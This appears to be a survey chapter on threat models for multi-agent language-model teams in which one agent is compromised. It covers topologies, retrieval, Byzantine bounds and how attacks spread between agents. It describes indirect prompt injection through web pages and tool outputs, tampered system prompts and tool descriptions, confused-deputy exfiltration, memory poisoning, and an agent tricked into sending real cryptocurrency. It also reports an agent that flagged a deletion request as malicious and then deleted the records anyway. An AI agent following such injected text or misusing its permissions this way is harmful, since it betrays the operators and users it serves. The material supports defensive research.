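# Threat models for multi-agent AI systems with one compromised agent

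## Agents, shared vector databases and threat models

A multi-agent system is a group of language-model programs, or agents, that exchange messages to complete one task. Developers use these systems to write software, handle customer requests or screen job applications, usually by giving each agent a narrow job and having it pass on its results. Agents tend to accept what other agents send them, and many systems also keep a shared store of notes that every agent can read. An attacker who takes control of one agent may therefore be able to influence the work of the others. An agent is compromised when an attacker controls its behaviour while the other agents still treat it as a legitimate part of the system.

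How much harm a compromised agent can do depends on how the agents pass messages, what they share, and what the attacker can read or change. Researchers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model, and any claim that an attack works or a defence holds depends on those assumptions.

### The four parts of an agent

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes software that prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function the model has selected) and includes the result in the next prompt.

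A compact notation for the parts of an agent comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, a paper that proposes a graph-based guard for agent teams. Agent number i is

C_i = (Base_i, Role_i, Mem_i, Plugin_i)

Base_i is the underlying language model. Role_i is the agent's job or persona, given in the system prompt, the standing instructions that also set the agent's limits. Mem_i is memory, which includes earlier interactions and outside knowledge. Plugin_i is the set of tools, such as a search engine or a document parser. Two agents with the same base model can behave quite differently because their roles, memories and tools differ.

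The single symbol for memory covers several kinds. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, distinguishes the active conversation window, stores that last for one session, long-term stores that persist across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. Text in the conversation window is lost when the conversation ends, whereas text in a long-term store remains available for later jobs. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, use the same four parts under different letters and allow a memory store to be private to one agent or shared by several. When two agents share a store, Mem_1 and Mem_2 overlap, so messages are no longer the only connection between the agents.

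### Rounds, topology and the team's answer

A team works in rounds. In the formulation of Wang and colleagues, the output of agent i in round t is

R_i(t) = C_i(system prompt, query, messages from neighbours)

where the neighbours are the agents that send to agent i. Each agent reads its instructions, the user's question and its neighbours' messages, and then answers. At the end of the round an aggregation function turns all the outputs into one result. It may be a majority vote, a summary that one agent writes, or simply the output of whichever agent spoke last. The process repeats for a set number of rounds or until some stopping rule ends it early.

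A team's topology is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) specify a system by its communication graph, a schedule of which agents speak in each round, and an aggregation rule. They built five-agent versions of several topologies and gave every agent the same base model, task and starting information, so the agents differed only in their position in the network. Three of these topologies recur throughout the literature.

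| Topology | Who receives what | Order of work | Who settles the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent sees only its predecessor's decision and reasons | One agent at a time, first to last | The last agent |
| Star | The centre exchanges messages with four outer agents, which do not hear one another | The centre, then the outer four, then the centre again | The central agent |
| Complete (fully connected) | Every agent sees the answers of all four others | All five at once, for three rounds | Majority vote on the last round |

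How a system decides its final result matters as much as how its agents are connected. In a majority vote among five agents, one compromised agent must win over at least two others. In a chain, a compromised last agent can write the result itself.

Studies also differ in when agents respond. Wang and colleagues let an agent respond only after every agent that sends to it has finished. This order is impossible in a complete graph, where every agent sends to every other. In Chataigner and colleagues' complete graph, all agents instead respond simultaneously, and each reads what the others wrote in the previous round. The first-round answers are therefore independent, and a hostile message cannot affect other agents until the second round.

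Papers can use the same name for different topologies, so their results for a "chain", for example, may describe rather different exposures. Messages in a chain travel one way in *Corrupting Ties*, but in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent can talk to both of its neighbours. If the third agent of five is compromised, its messages can influence two others in the one-way chain and, given enough rounds, all four in the two-way chain.

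### Retrieval from a vector database

Agents also obtain text by searching vector databases, which store texts as lists of numbers and return those closest in meaning to a query. Adding the results to a language model's prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation. *REIS* (2025), a paper on faster retrieval hardware, divides the technique into indexing, retrieval and generation.

The first step is indexing, in which an embedding model converts each stored text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. *REIS* gives 768 to 8,192 numbers as a common range for the length of an embedding. *TailorSQL* (2025), a paper on turning plain-language questions into database queries, points out that the system can index texts before any query arrives.

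At retrieval time the system embeds the query as well and compares it with the stored embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for a query q and a stored record d is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

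Lists of two numbers are enough to see the arithmetic. Let the query be (3, 4), whose length is 5, and let the database hold four records:

- Record A is (4, 3), also of length 5. Its score is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96.
- Record B is (6, 8), of length 10. Its score is (18 + 32) / (5×10) = 1.
- Record C is (5, 0), of length 5. Its score is 15/25 = 0.6.
- Record D is (−4, 3), of length 5. Its score is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0.

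The system ranks the records and keeps the k best, where the designer chooses k. With k = 2, it keeps records B and A. Record B is twice as long as the query and still scores a perfect 1, because only direction counts. Many systems therefore scale every list to length 1 in advance, so that the top of the fraction alone gives the score. For example, (0.6, 0.8) against (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, as before. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), which describes a tool for spotting machine-written peer reviews, does this with 7,772 stored reviews of 384 numbers each and returns the five closest.

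In the generation step, the system adds the top-ranked texts to the prompt. *Leveraging Language Models and RAG for Efficient Knowledge Discovery in Clinical Environments* (2026) uses a simple method, concatenating the query and the retrieved documents in order of rank. The model then answers with all of that text in its context.

Cosine similarity measures how close texts are in meaning, not whether they are true or who wrote them. A false statement about a company's prices can be as similar to a question about those prices as a true one. Simple top-k retrieval also returns k records regardless of quality, so weak matches enter the prompt when nothing better exists, and a new record that scores well pushes out an older one. Xiong and colleagues treat a stored record as a text with metadata, including who may read it and its provenance, meaning where the text came from and who wrote it. This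 metadata does not affect the ranking unless the designer adds a rule that uses it.

For security purposes, a vector database counts as shared when several agents read it and at least one of them can write to it.

### An invented team of six

An invented team of six agents prepares briefings on suppliers for a manufacturing firm. The agents are a planner that divides up each request, a web researcher that reads outside websites, an analyst, a coder that runs calculations, a reviewer, and a writer that produces the briefing. The researcher sends messages only to the analyst. All six agents read one vector database, but only the researcher and the analyst can write to it. Each query returns the top 3 records.

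Suppose that on Monday the researcher finds a delivery time on a supplier's website, reports it to the analyst and stores it as a record in the database. On Thursday the writer, working on a different briefing, searches the database for delivery times. If Monday's record is among the three closest matches, it enters the writer's prompt, although the researcher has never sent the writer a message. A diagram of the team's messages would omit this connection, because its only arrow from the researcher goes to the analyst. A full description of the team needs both the message graph and a list of which agents may read and write the database.

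### What a threat model states

A threat model for such a team should state the attacker's goal, capability, knowledge and persistence.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property under attack. An attacker may want to deny others timely use of the system (availability), make it produce what the attacker wants (integrity), or extract restricted information (privacy). With generative models, an attacker may also want to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. A briefing that recommends the wrong supplier is an integrity failure, and a team of agents that keeps arguing and never delivers is an availability failure.

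Capability is what the attacker can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* lists capabilities that include controlling training data, sending queries, altering the model itself, and "resource control", which means changing documents or web pages that the model will take in while it runs. Chu instead classifies attackers by position: outside the system, inside it as a legitimate but malicious user, or upstream among the suppliers of models and tools. For a compromised agent, either description must also specify which of the four parts of C_i the attacker can access, because control over an agent can be partial.

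An attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box access, where the attacker sees only a model's inputs and outputs, to white-box access, where the attacker sees everything, including the model's weights. Gray-box access lies in between. In a multi-agent system, it also matters whether the attacker knows the topology, the other agents' system prompts or which embedding model the database uses.

Chu classifies attackers by persistence, which separates those who act once from those who keep up a campaign over many sessions. Chu also classifies attacks by the delay between planting hostile content and the resulting harm, because an attacker who acts only once can plant a record that does damage weeks later.

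A good threat model also includes the attacker's limits. Xiong and colleagues assume an attacker who controls one or a few ordinary-looking agents and can add memories through normal work or place them directly in any store within reach. This attacker cannot edit other agents' private stores, alter the topology or change the hidden scores that their guard keeps for each record. The attacker wants a poisoned record, one planted to influence later tasks, to survive long enough to steer an honest agent. Unless they say otherwise, Xiong and colleagues also assume that the attacker is unaware of the guard. This assumption favours the defender and excludes an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to get round it.

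A modest threat model for the supplier team might assume an attacker who wants the briefing to favour one supplier. The attacker can edit a web page that the researcher is likely to read, but has no access to the firm's systems. They guess that some automated agent will visit the page, know nothing about the other five agents, and edit the page once.

An attacker in this position would probably try prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which a database executes commands hidden in ordinary input. The injection is direct when the system's main user supplies the text, and indirect when a third party plants it in something the system will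 read, such as the supplier's web page. Wang and colleagues instead use "prompt injection" for adversarial content in an agent's system prompt, which puts the attacker in a stronger position than control of one web page.

Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is met, but each study chooses its own goal and denominator. Wang and colleagues report the proportion of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. They count wrong answers whatever the cause, so the rate can be high before the agents have discussed anything. In a chain of agents built on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, answering commonsense questions, the rate rose from 29.06% in the opening round to 45.93% after three rounds of discussion, and this rise is more informative than the final figure. *MESA* (2026) reports a rate for each communication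 link and averages these rates over tasks and models.

Chataigner and colleagues count how many decisions change compared with a run that nobody interfered with, rather than defining success. They also compare undisturbed runs with each other, because language models can answer differently from one run to the next. For some of their models, the variation between undisturbed runs was substantial.

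Measuring an attack's success rate by agents instead of by attempts can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an attacker tries ten times to get a false delivery time into the supplier team's briefing, and each time the writer is the only one of the six agents to repeat it. All ten briefings are wrong, so the success rate is 100% by attempts but about 17% by agents. If the other five agents repeat the falsehood and the writer leaves it out, the rates are 0% by attempts and 83% by agents.

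## What it means for one agent to be compromised

An agent may be called "compromised" whether an attacker controls all of it or hardly any of it. Someone who edits a supplier's web page and someone who can log in to the firm's server could both make the supplier team's researcher agent report a false delivery time. Only the one with the server login could also rewrite the agent's instructions or delete the logs.

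### Five grades of control

An attacker can have one of five levels of control, ranging from only supplying text to controlling the database or the host (the computer the agents run on).

| Grade | What the attacker can do | What the attacker cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Content | Change something an agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output | Write as a member of the team, or directly change any agent's instructions, tools or memory |
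| 2. Membership | Take part as one team member and write that member's replies | Write to memory directly, control the search, or change other agents' prompts and replies |
| 3. System prompt | Rewrite one agent's standing instructions | Replace that agent's tools, write to its memory directly, or change other agents' instructions |
| 4. Tools and memory | Also choose that agent's tools and what it writes to memory | Exceed the agent's permissions or edit stores it cannot reach |
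| 5. Database or host | Add records without going through any agent; with the host, also alter the programs that run on it | With the database alone, rewrite prompts or send messages as a member |

At grade 1, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls content that at least one of six agents processes "but does not control the agents themselves". The content may be a user's input, a retrieved document, a reply from an outside service or a database record.

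*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) describes an insider that belongs at grade 2. It is an ordinary member of a debating team and can affect the system only through its own replies. It can still get false guidance into shared memory, because the team saves the records of successful discussions. This attacker has little control but knows a good deal. It knows the sequence of tasks in advance, which task it wants the team to get wrong, and which wrong answer it wants the team to give, but it doesn't know the correct answer.

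For grade 3, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, a benchmark of attacks on agent teams, model the compromise of a single agent as a change to one system prompt in the list:

(p_1, …, p_j + δ_j, …, p_N)

Here p_j is the system prompt of agent j and δ_j is the attacker's addition. All other prompts stay the same. The attacker knows each agent's role and tools but not the parameters of the underlying models. The benchmark's formula also adds attack tools to the toolkit, so its tests fall between grades 3 and 4.

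Wang and colleagues attack the components of grade 4 (an agent's prompt, memory and tools) in separate experiments. In the memory experiments, they insert false messages into the attacking agent's own context. No experiment combines all three components, so the results may understate what a grade 4 attacker could do.

The closest match for grade 5 is the attacker in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), who can insert text into the retrieval database but cannot see the embedding model, the retrieval method or the language models' weights. Lupinacci and colleagues consider this assumption realistic when a third party hosts the database or nobody verifies its contents. The attacker aims to run malware on the host, and so gains control of the host only if the attack succeeds.

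A higher grade does not always include the abilities of the lower ones. An attacker who can insert database records may be unable to send messages as a team member, which the insider at grade 2 does routinely. Attackers can also move between grades during an attack, for instance by using a poisoned document to gain control of the host.

### Hostile users, faulty agents and Byzantine agents

A hostile user sends requests from outside the team. Kavathekar and colleagues include two such attacks. In one, the attacker adds an instruction to the user's query, and in the other, a false claim that the request comes from someone in authority. Neither attack changes any agent's system prompt. A compromised agent has an advantage over a hostile user because its output reaches the other agents as work from within the team, and a team that checks requests from users may not check messages between its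 own members.

A faulty agent can do similar damage without an attacker. The analyst might misread a table and pass on a delivery time of 40 days instead of 14. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, count such an agent as Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a member that may deviate from correct behaviour in any way. They divide Byzantine agents into faulty ones, which follow the team's procedure but produce wrong answers, and adversarial ones, which need not follow it and may tell different neighbours different things. The other agents cannot tell which kind an agent is. However, a faulty agent may correct its answer in response to its neighbours' answers.

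"Byzantine" therefore describes the worst an agent might do, without specifying the cause. A designer can treat a compromised agent as Byzantine, but this often overstates the attacker's power. For example, someone who has edited one web page cannot choose what the researcher agent will tell each of the other agents in each round.

Researchers also use the word for quite different adversaries:

- Kavathekar and colleagues mean an agent that produces inconsistent or nonsensical output, which they consider easier to detect than persuasion.
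- Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, let Byzantine agents propose any value but require them to send the same message to everyone. These agents also cannot forge identities or suppress messages.
- Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, allow them to send conflicting answers, stay silent and collude.

A claim that a system tolerates Byzantine agents means little until the reader knows which of these behaviours its designers allowed.

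Colluding agents are two or more malicious agents that coordinate. *TAMAS* distinguishes them from a single compromised agent and from contradicting agents, which are two agents with similar jobs that disrupt the task by giving conflicting information. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares a "seeded" attack, in which one compromised agent introduces unsupported claims in the first round, with a "coordinated" attack, in which two compromised agents make matching false claims. In the coordinated attack, the second agent appears to confirm the first independently. The threat model depends on how many agents the attacker controls, so one person who controls both the analyst and the reviewer counts as two compromised agents.

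### The one-third bound and the F-local model

Classical theory limits how many bad members a group can tolerate. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making agents reliable by majority vote, credits the best-known limit to the 1982 paper by Lamport and colleagues on the "Byzantine generals". Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state it for N agents that can all communicate directly, of which B are Byzantine. An algorithm that guarantees exact agreement among the honest agents exists if and only if

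N ≥ 3B + 1

If B agents are bad, they must make up less than one third of the group, and the honest agents need at least B + 1 rounds of messages.

A group of three shows where the limit comes from. Suppose agent X tells agent Y "yes" and agent Z "no". When Y and Z compare what they heard, Y cannot tell whether X told them different things or Z is misreporting what X said. With a fourth agent, three agents hear from X and can pass on what they heard. If X is the liar, the three honest recipients hold the same set of reports and can apply the same majority rule. If one recipient lies, the other two outvote it. A team of six could therefore tolerate one Byzantine agent if all six communicated directly, but tolerating two would take at least seven agents.

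Sparser networks must also satisfy B < κ/2, where κ is the smallest number of agents whose removal would disconnect the network. Removing the centre of a star or a middle agent of a two-way chain splits the team, so κ is 1 in both and the condition fails even for B = 1. Of the three five-agent topologies introduced earlier, only the complete graph meets both conditions against one Byzantine agent.

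The F-local model counts bad agents within each neighbourhood instead of across the whole team. Lee and colleagues take it from work on resilient networks by LeBlanc and colleagues in 2013. A set S of bad agents is F-local if every agent i outside S satisfies

|N_i ∩ S| ≤ F

where N_i is the set of agents that exchange messages with agent i. In words, no good agent has more than F bad neighbours.

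This bound can allow a majority of the agents to be bad. In a two-way chain of nine agents where agents 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9 are bad, each good agent (2, 3, 6 and 7) has exactly one bad neighbour, so the bad set is 1-local. The good agents form two pairs that can reach each other only through bad agents.

An F-local bound therefore also needs a condition on the network, which Lee and colleagues require to be (F+1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. In an (F+1)-robust network, every agent has at least F + 1 neighbours, so an agent that ignores F of them still receives information from at least one. Information can also still spread from some agent to the entire team after every agent has ignored up to F neighbours.

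A single compromised agent is 1-local wherever it sits, but whether the team can contain it depends on the network. In a star network, each outer agent's only neighbour is the centre, so the network is not 2-robust and the guarantee does not apply.

### Deceived or compromised?

An agent that obeys one poisoned web page is a borderline case of compromise. Paul and Nandy begin with an attacker who controls no agents, but they later call the agents this attacker manipulates "compromised". In their opening example, a compliance agent reads a hostile instruction in a tool's output and sends a tainted approval to the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. The orchestrator passes the approval on without rechecking it.

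An agent is compromised when hostile text changes the job it does, rather than only the information it works with. If a supplier's page gives a false delivery time and a research agent reports it accurately, the agent has been deceived but has still done its normal job. If text on the page makes the agent leave out competing suppliers, the attacker has changed the job, and the agent is compromised at least while that text remains in its context. The compromise can outlast the conversation if the agent saves the text to long-term memory.

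The customer receives a misleading briefing whether the researcher was deceived or compromised, but the cleanup differs. If the researcher was deceived, a defender can correct the delivery time and look for copies of the wrong one, whereas a compromised researcher gives the defender reason to doubt everything it produced after reading the page, including work on other suppliers.

The line between deceiving an agent and controlling it is not always sharp. For example, a page might contain a false "industry rule" that only approved suppliers may appear in briefings. The researcher agent could accept this as a fact and still act exactly as the attacker wants. A deceived agent also resembles the faulty agent that Lee and colleagues describe, because both follow the team's procedure and produce a wrong answer, but an attacker caused the deceived agent's error.

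### When all six agents run the same model

"One compromised agent" describes the attacker's access, not how vulnerable the other agents are. If all six members of the supplier team run the same base model, text that steers the researcher may well steer the analyst if it gets there. Their different roles, tools and memories offer some protection, but it isn't safe to assume that six copies of one model will fail independently.

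Susceptibility differs between models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how far an attack spread through simulated populations of 30 agents, with three populations for each target model. The attack reached 60–80% of agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% of those built on Kimi-K2.6, and at least 90% of those built on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A team that mixes models might therefore slow an attack, but separate results for each model do not show how a mixture would behave.

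Shared weaknesses also undermine voting. *The Six Sigma Agent* treats ordinary model errors as crash faults, meaning failures without hostile intent. On that assumption, 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f failures, instead of the 3f + 1 that Byzantine agents require. Five agents can then outvote the wrong ones as long as no more than two are wrong at once. But a question that misleads the model they share could make all five wrong in the same way, and an attacker who finds such a question doesn't need to compromise any agent.

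Assuming a single compromised agent is still useful when all the agents run the same model, because the attacker can write instructions for only one agent directly and must reach the others through messages, shared memory or some other channel. In the multi-agent setting of Lupinacci and colleagues, only one agent deals with the user and the outside world, and the rest work entirely from what it passes on, so hostile content can enter only through that agent even if every agent would accept it.

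### Agents attacked at the start and agents infected later

Honest agents may come to repeat a compromised agent's false claim. Wang and colleagues describe this with a growing series of sets:

V_atk(0) ⊆ V_atk(1) ⊆ … ⊆ V_atk(t)

V_atk(0) contains the agents the attacker reached at the start. Each later set contains those agents and any others that their messages have corrupted by that round. The symbol ⊆ means that each set is contained in the next, so the sets never shrink.

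*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates the agents under direct attack, labelled V_atk, from infected agents. An agent is infected in round k if it is not in V_atk, the attack had not succeeded on it in round 0, and the attack has succeeded on it by round k. The paper places Wang and colleagues among the researchers who consider only the initial attackers. This criticism seems too strong, since Wang and colleagues' growing sets clearly include agents corrupted later, although they put original attackers and infected agents under one label.

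The distinction between attacking agents and the agents they infect matters for cleanup. Zhou and colleagues let attacking agents act for one round, then compared ways of responding. When they dealt only with the attackers, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when they also dealt with the infected agents. Removing the attackers did not stop the agents they had already persuaded from spreading the claim.

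The test for infection never counts an agent as infected if it was already wrong in round 0, even if the attacker later strengthens its error. But it can count an agent as infected when the agent changed its answer by chance.

Infected agents can also recover. *Cowpox* (2025), a study of how to immunize agent populations against spreading attacks, therefore reports both the share of agents currently infected and the share ever infected. Suppose the supplier team's researcher is compromised and the analyst repeats its false delivery time in round 1. The reviewer and the writer adopt it in round 2. In round 3 the reviewer checks the contract and corrects itself. The team then has one agent attacked at the start, two others currently infected and three others ever infected. "The number of compromised agents" could therefore be one, three or four, depending on whether it counts only the attacked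 agent, also those currently infected, or also those ever infected.

Whether an infection grows depends on how quickly agents pass it on and how quickly they recover. *Agent Smith* (2024), an early study of a hostile image spreading between agents that can read pictures, models N agents chatting in pairs. If c is the infected share, the expected share of newly infected agents in one round is

βc(1 − c)/2

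where β is the infection rate. While c is small, this is close to βc/2. If infected agents recover at rate γ, the share that recovers is γc. The infection therefore dies out when β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise it can start from a single agent, and the number of rounds it needs to reach a given share grows only with the logarithm of N. By this model, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

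Infection can also spread more slowly. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the number of infected agents grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps for most models. According to the paper, the rate at which agents exchanged files and other work products limited the spread. This slower pattern fits a team with few channels better than the model of constant paired conversations does.

The phrase "one compromised agent" is therefore most precise when it refers to V_atk(0). An infected agent that only repeats a false delivery time is deceived, in the sense used above, but one that adopts the attacker's instructions and passes them on is compromised in practice, even though the attacker never accessed it directly.

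### Why the classical guarantees transfer poorly

Classical guarantees usually assume that an honest member follows a fixed rule and computes the same result whenever it receives the same messages. Language-model agents often break this assumption. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that an agent may be authorised and correct even though its reasoning differs from one run to the next. Older theory allows for randomness, for example in scheduling, but each member still runs deterministic logic. With language models, a monitor that treats every difference as a fault will flag healthy agents, while a more lenient monitor makes it easier for a compromised agent to go undetected.

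Agreement is also harder to define. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that classical protocols require values to match byte for byte, and language models do not reliably produce such matches. One agent may answer "14 days" and another "two weeks", and a simple protocol would record a conflict even though the answers mean the same thing.

Infection can also raise B. In the classical setting, an honest member that receives a lie keeps following the rule, so B stays the same. An honest language-model agent may instead believe the lie and begin to argue for it. Six fully connected agents with one compromised member satisfy N ≥ 3B + 1, but if a second agent starts to behave like the first, the team would need seven members to satisfy it.

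Experiments suggest that agents struggle to agree even without an attacker. Berdoz and colleagues asked groups of agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50, and gave no agent a reason to prefer any particular number. In 600 runs without Byzantine agents, only 41.6% ended with every agent holding the same number, chosen from the group's starting numbers. Groups failed mainly by running out of time and seldom by settling on a corrupted value. Mentioning in the prompt that Byzantine agents might exist reduced the success rate of the larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 75.4% to 59.1%. Both models in the study were small, so current frontier models may do better.

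Defenders of the classical approach reply that such failures do not contradict the theory. As Anand and Pappas stress, the one-third bound guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, and a prompted language model is not that algorithm. They therefore added a fixed filter around the agents, which discarded the B highest and B lowest proposals before each agent chose its next number. In a group of 15 honest and two Byzantine agents, this raised the rate of agreement from 10% to 100% over ten trials. With no Byzantine agents, a filter set to discard six values from each end raised it from 60% to 100%. The filter seems to have corrected ordinary variation between agents as well as sabotage.

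This evidence is encouraging but narrow. The Byzantine agents pushed towards extreme values, which the filter removes, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that proposals inside the honest range could evade it. Supplier recommendations also have no natural order, unlike numbers, which can be sorted from low to high.

Jo and Park handle ordinary errors by assuming that honest agents' answers, even poor ones, are no more anomalous than a known probability distribution would predict. That distribution would be hard to establish for open-ended work such as supplier briefings. The design also assumes that a majority of agents are honest, instead of the two thirds that the classical bound requires, and has the agents sign their messages.

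Another reply is that language models can judge whether a message makes sense, an ability the classical theory does not include. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language-model agents were more reliable than traditional agents across several network topologies and attributes this to their capacity to reflect and discriminate. It proposes giving more weight to confident agents. Lee and colleagues object that an adversary can claim full confidence, and they instead have each agent score its neighbours' answers. They tested both methods on competition mathematics with four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries. The majority answer of the honest agents was correct on 93.3% of problems with neighbour scoring and on 10.0% with confidence weighting.

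Three bad agents out of seven is more than the classical bound allows, but the result does not contradict the theorem, which concerns guaranteed exact agreement whatever the bad agents do. The other agents faced one kind of adversary and could check each mathematical answer on its merits. An agent can check a supplier's delivery time only by consulting a source that the attacker does not control.

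## Manipulating an agent's prompt, tools and retrieval memory

To mislead a team of agents through one member, an attacker can change that agent's system prompt, interfere with its tools or plant records in the memory it searches. A changed system prompt affects everything the agent does from then on, while a planted record has no effect until the agent retrieves it during a later task.

### Changing the system prompt

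The software that runs an agent normally sends the system prompt to the model with every call, so a change takes effect almost at once and lasts until someone restores the original. In the single-agent attack that Kavathekar and colleagues model, where agent j's system prompt changes from p_j to p_j + δ_j, the attacker's aim is to maximise

E_q [ 1( M(q, O, {T_i + T_i^e}, {p_1, …, p_j + δ_j, …, p_N}) = a_m ) ]

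M is the team, q is the user's query and O is what the agents observe while they work. The attacker adds the attack tools T_i^e to agent i's set of tools, T_i, and wants the team to carry out the malicious action a_m. The indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the team carries out a_m and 0 otherwise, so its average over queries is the attack success rate. The attacker alters neither q nor O, so the user is honest and the incoming data are sound.

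The benchmark has five teams of four agents each, working in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each team faces ten tasks for each type of attack, so every success rate for a given model is based on 50 tasks. In the single-agent attack, the added instructions direct one agent to give wrong answers, sabotage its tools or fill the conversation with noise. A language model, together with checks on which tools the agents called, classifies each run as an immediate refusal, a delayed refusal, a failed attempt at the malicious task or a successful attack.

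Kavathekar and colleagues ran these tests on ten models and several ways of organising the team. The single compromised agent succeeded in 20% to 70% of runs, depending on the model and how the team was organised. Averaged over the ten models, the rate was 43.6% when a central agent assigned the work, and 47.4% both when agents took turns in a fixed order and when each agent chose who would go next. The model mattered much more. When a central agent assigned the work, for example, the rate was 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 60% with Qwen3-32B.

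The teams almost never refused. In nearly all of the unsuccessful attacks, the agents tried to carry out the malicious task and failed, and more capable models might have completed some of these tasks. All ten models are now well out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

In the same benchmark, a malicious instruction in the user's query succeeded more often than a compromised agent, working in about 81% of runs under the central agent. One likely reason is that the whole team treats the query as its task, whereas a changed system prompt reaches the other agents only through what agent j tells them. The compromised agent was also crude, producing errors and noise, and a more persuasive one might have succeeded more often.

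A changed system prompt should be easy to detect, because a defender can compare the prompt in use with the approved copy. The comparison fails if the attacker can also edit the approved copy, or if the prompt is supposed to change between sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose prompt does change between sessions, HERMES, which copies its long-term memory into its system prompt at the start of each one. An attacker who gets one sentence into that memory can change the system prompt without editing the prompt file, and the change looks like normal operation.

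### Interfering with tools

A false tool output is text written by the attacker that a working tool returns, such as the supplier's web page with its hostile instruction. Kavathekar and colleagues represent this as changing O to O ⊕ x^e, where x^e is the injected instruction, while leaving the system prompts and the user's query unchanged. In their tests, the attack succeeded in an average of 27.4% of runs under a central agent and 56.4% when agents took turns. Under the central agent, it succeeded more often against open-weight models (39.2%) than closed ones (15.6%).

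In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested a false output on an agent built with ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They gave the agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet, and told it to post and answer replies. One reply asked it to transfer 0.001 ETH to another address, and the agent did so, first on a test network and then with real funds. A false output usually stops affecting an agent once it leaves the agent's context, but the transfer was irreversible.

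An investigator can find a false output in the tool log if the log keeps the full text. A log that records only a web page's address may be useless, because the attacker can restore the original page afterwards.

An attacker can also alter a tool's description. An agent reads a short description of each tool to decide which one to use and what information to give it. Whoever provides the tool may be able to edit that description without changing the tool's code. In the supplier team, the operator of a currency converter could add an instruction to its description for the researcher to send its working notes with each amount. The converter would still return correct figures, so nobody checking the results would notice that the operator had received the notes.

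An altered tool description takes effect when the agent next loads its tools. It can influence tasks even if the agent never calls the tool, because the description is in the agent's context either way. The altered description remains until someone replaces it, and defenders can detect the change by comparing versions only if they kept the earlier one. Kavathekar and colleagues' benchmark adds new malicious tools to the toolkit, so its results do not measure this attack directly.

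An attacker can also get the agent to misuse its legitimate permissions without changing its tools. This is an example of the confused-deputy problem in computer security, in which someone who lacks a permission tricks a program that has it into using it on their behalf.

Suppose the supplier team's researcher may read the firm's current contracts, to compare them with new offers, and may email suppliers to ask for quotes. Text on one supplier's web page leads it to include a competing supplier's contract prices in its next request. The firm's systems allow the researcher to read the contracts and send the email because they check which agent is acting, but not whose purpose the action serves. The supplier has no right to see those prices, yet it obtains them without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

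The ElizaOS transfer has the same structure. The framework protects the wallet's private key from theft by keeping it in a sandbox where the language model cannot read it. The model still controls when the agent makes a payment, so the sandbox does not stop the agent from spending the money. Patlan and colleagues note that developers could remove the agent's ability to send funds, though it would then be of little use for trading.

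It would be risky to rely on the agent to notice manipulation. In one of Kavathekar and colleagues' runs, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them anyway. A misused permission appears in an ordinary log as an authorised action, so an investigator has to work out from the context that it served the wrong person.

### Three stages for a poisoned record

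Poisoning an agent's memory takes longer than either of the other routes and can fail at more points. The memory system must store the record, a later search must retrieve it, and the agent must then follow it. The chance that the attack works on a given later task is therefore

P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(followed, if retrieved)

If each of the three stages succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 51% of the time. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the first stage alone, while other studies use it for the effect on the agent's answer.

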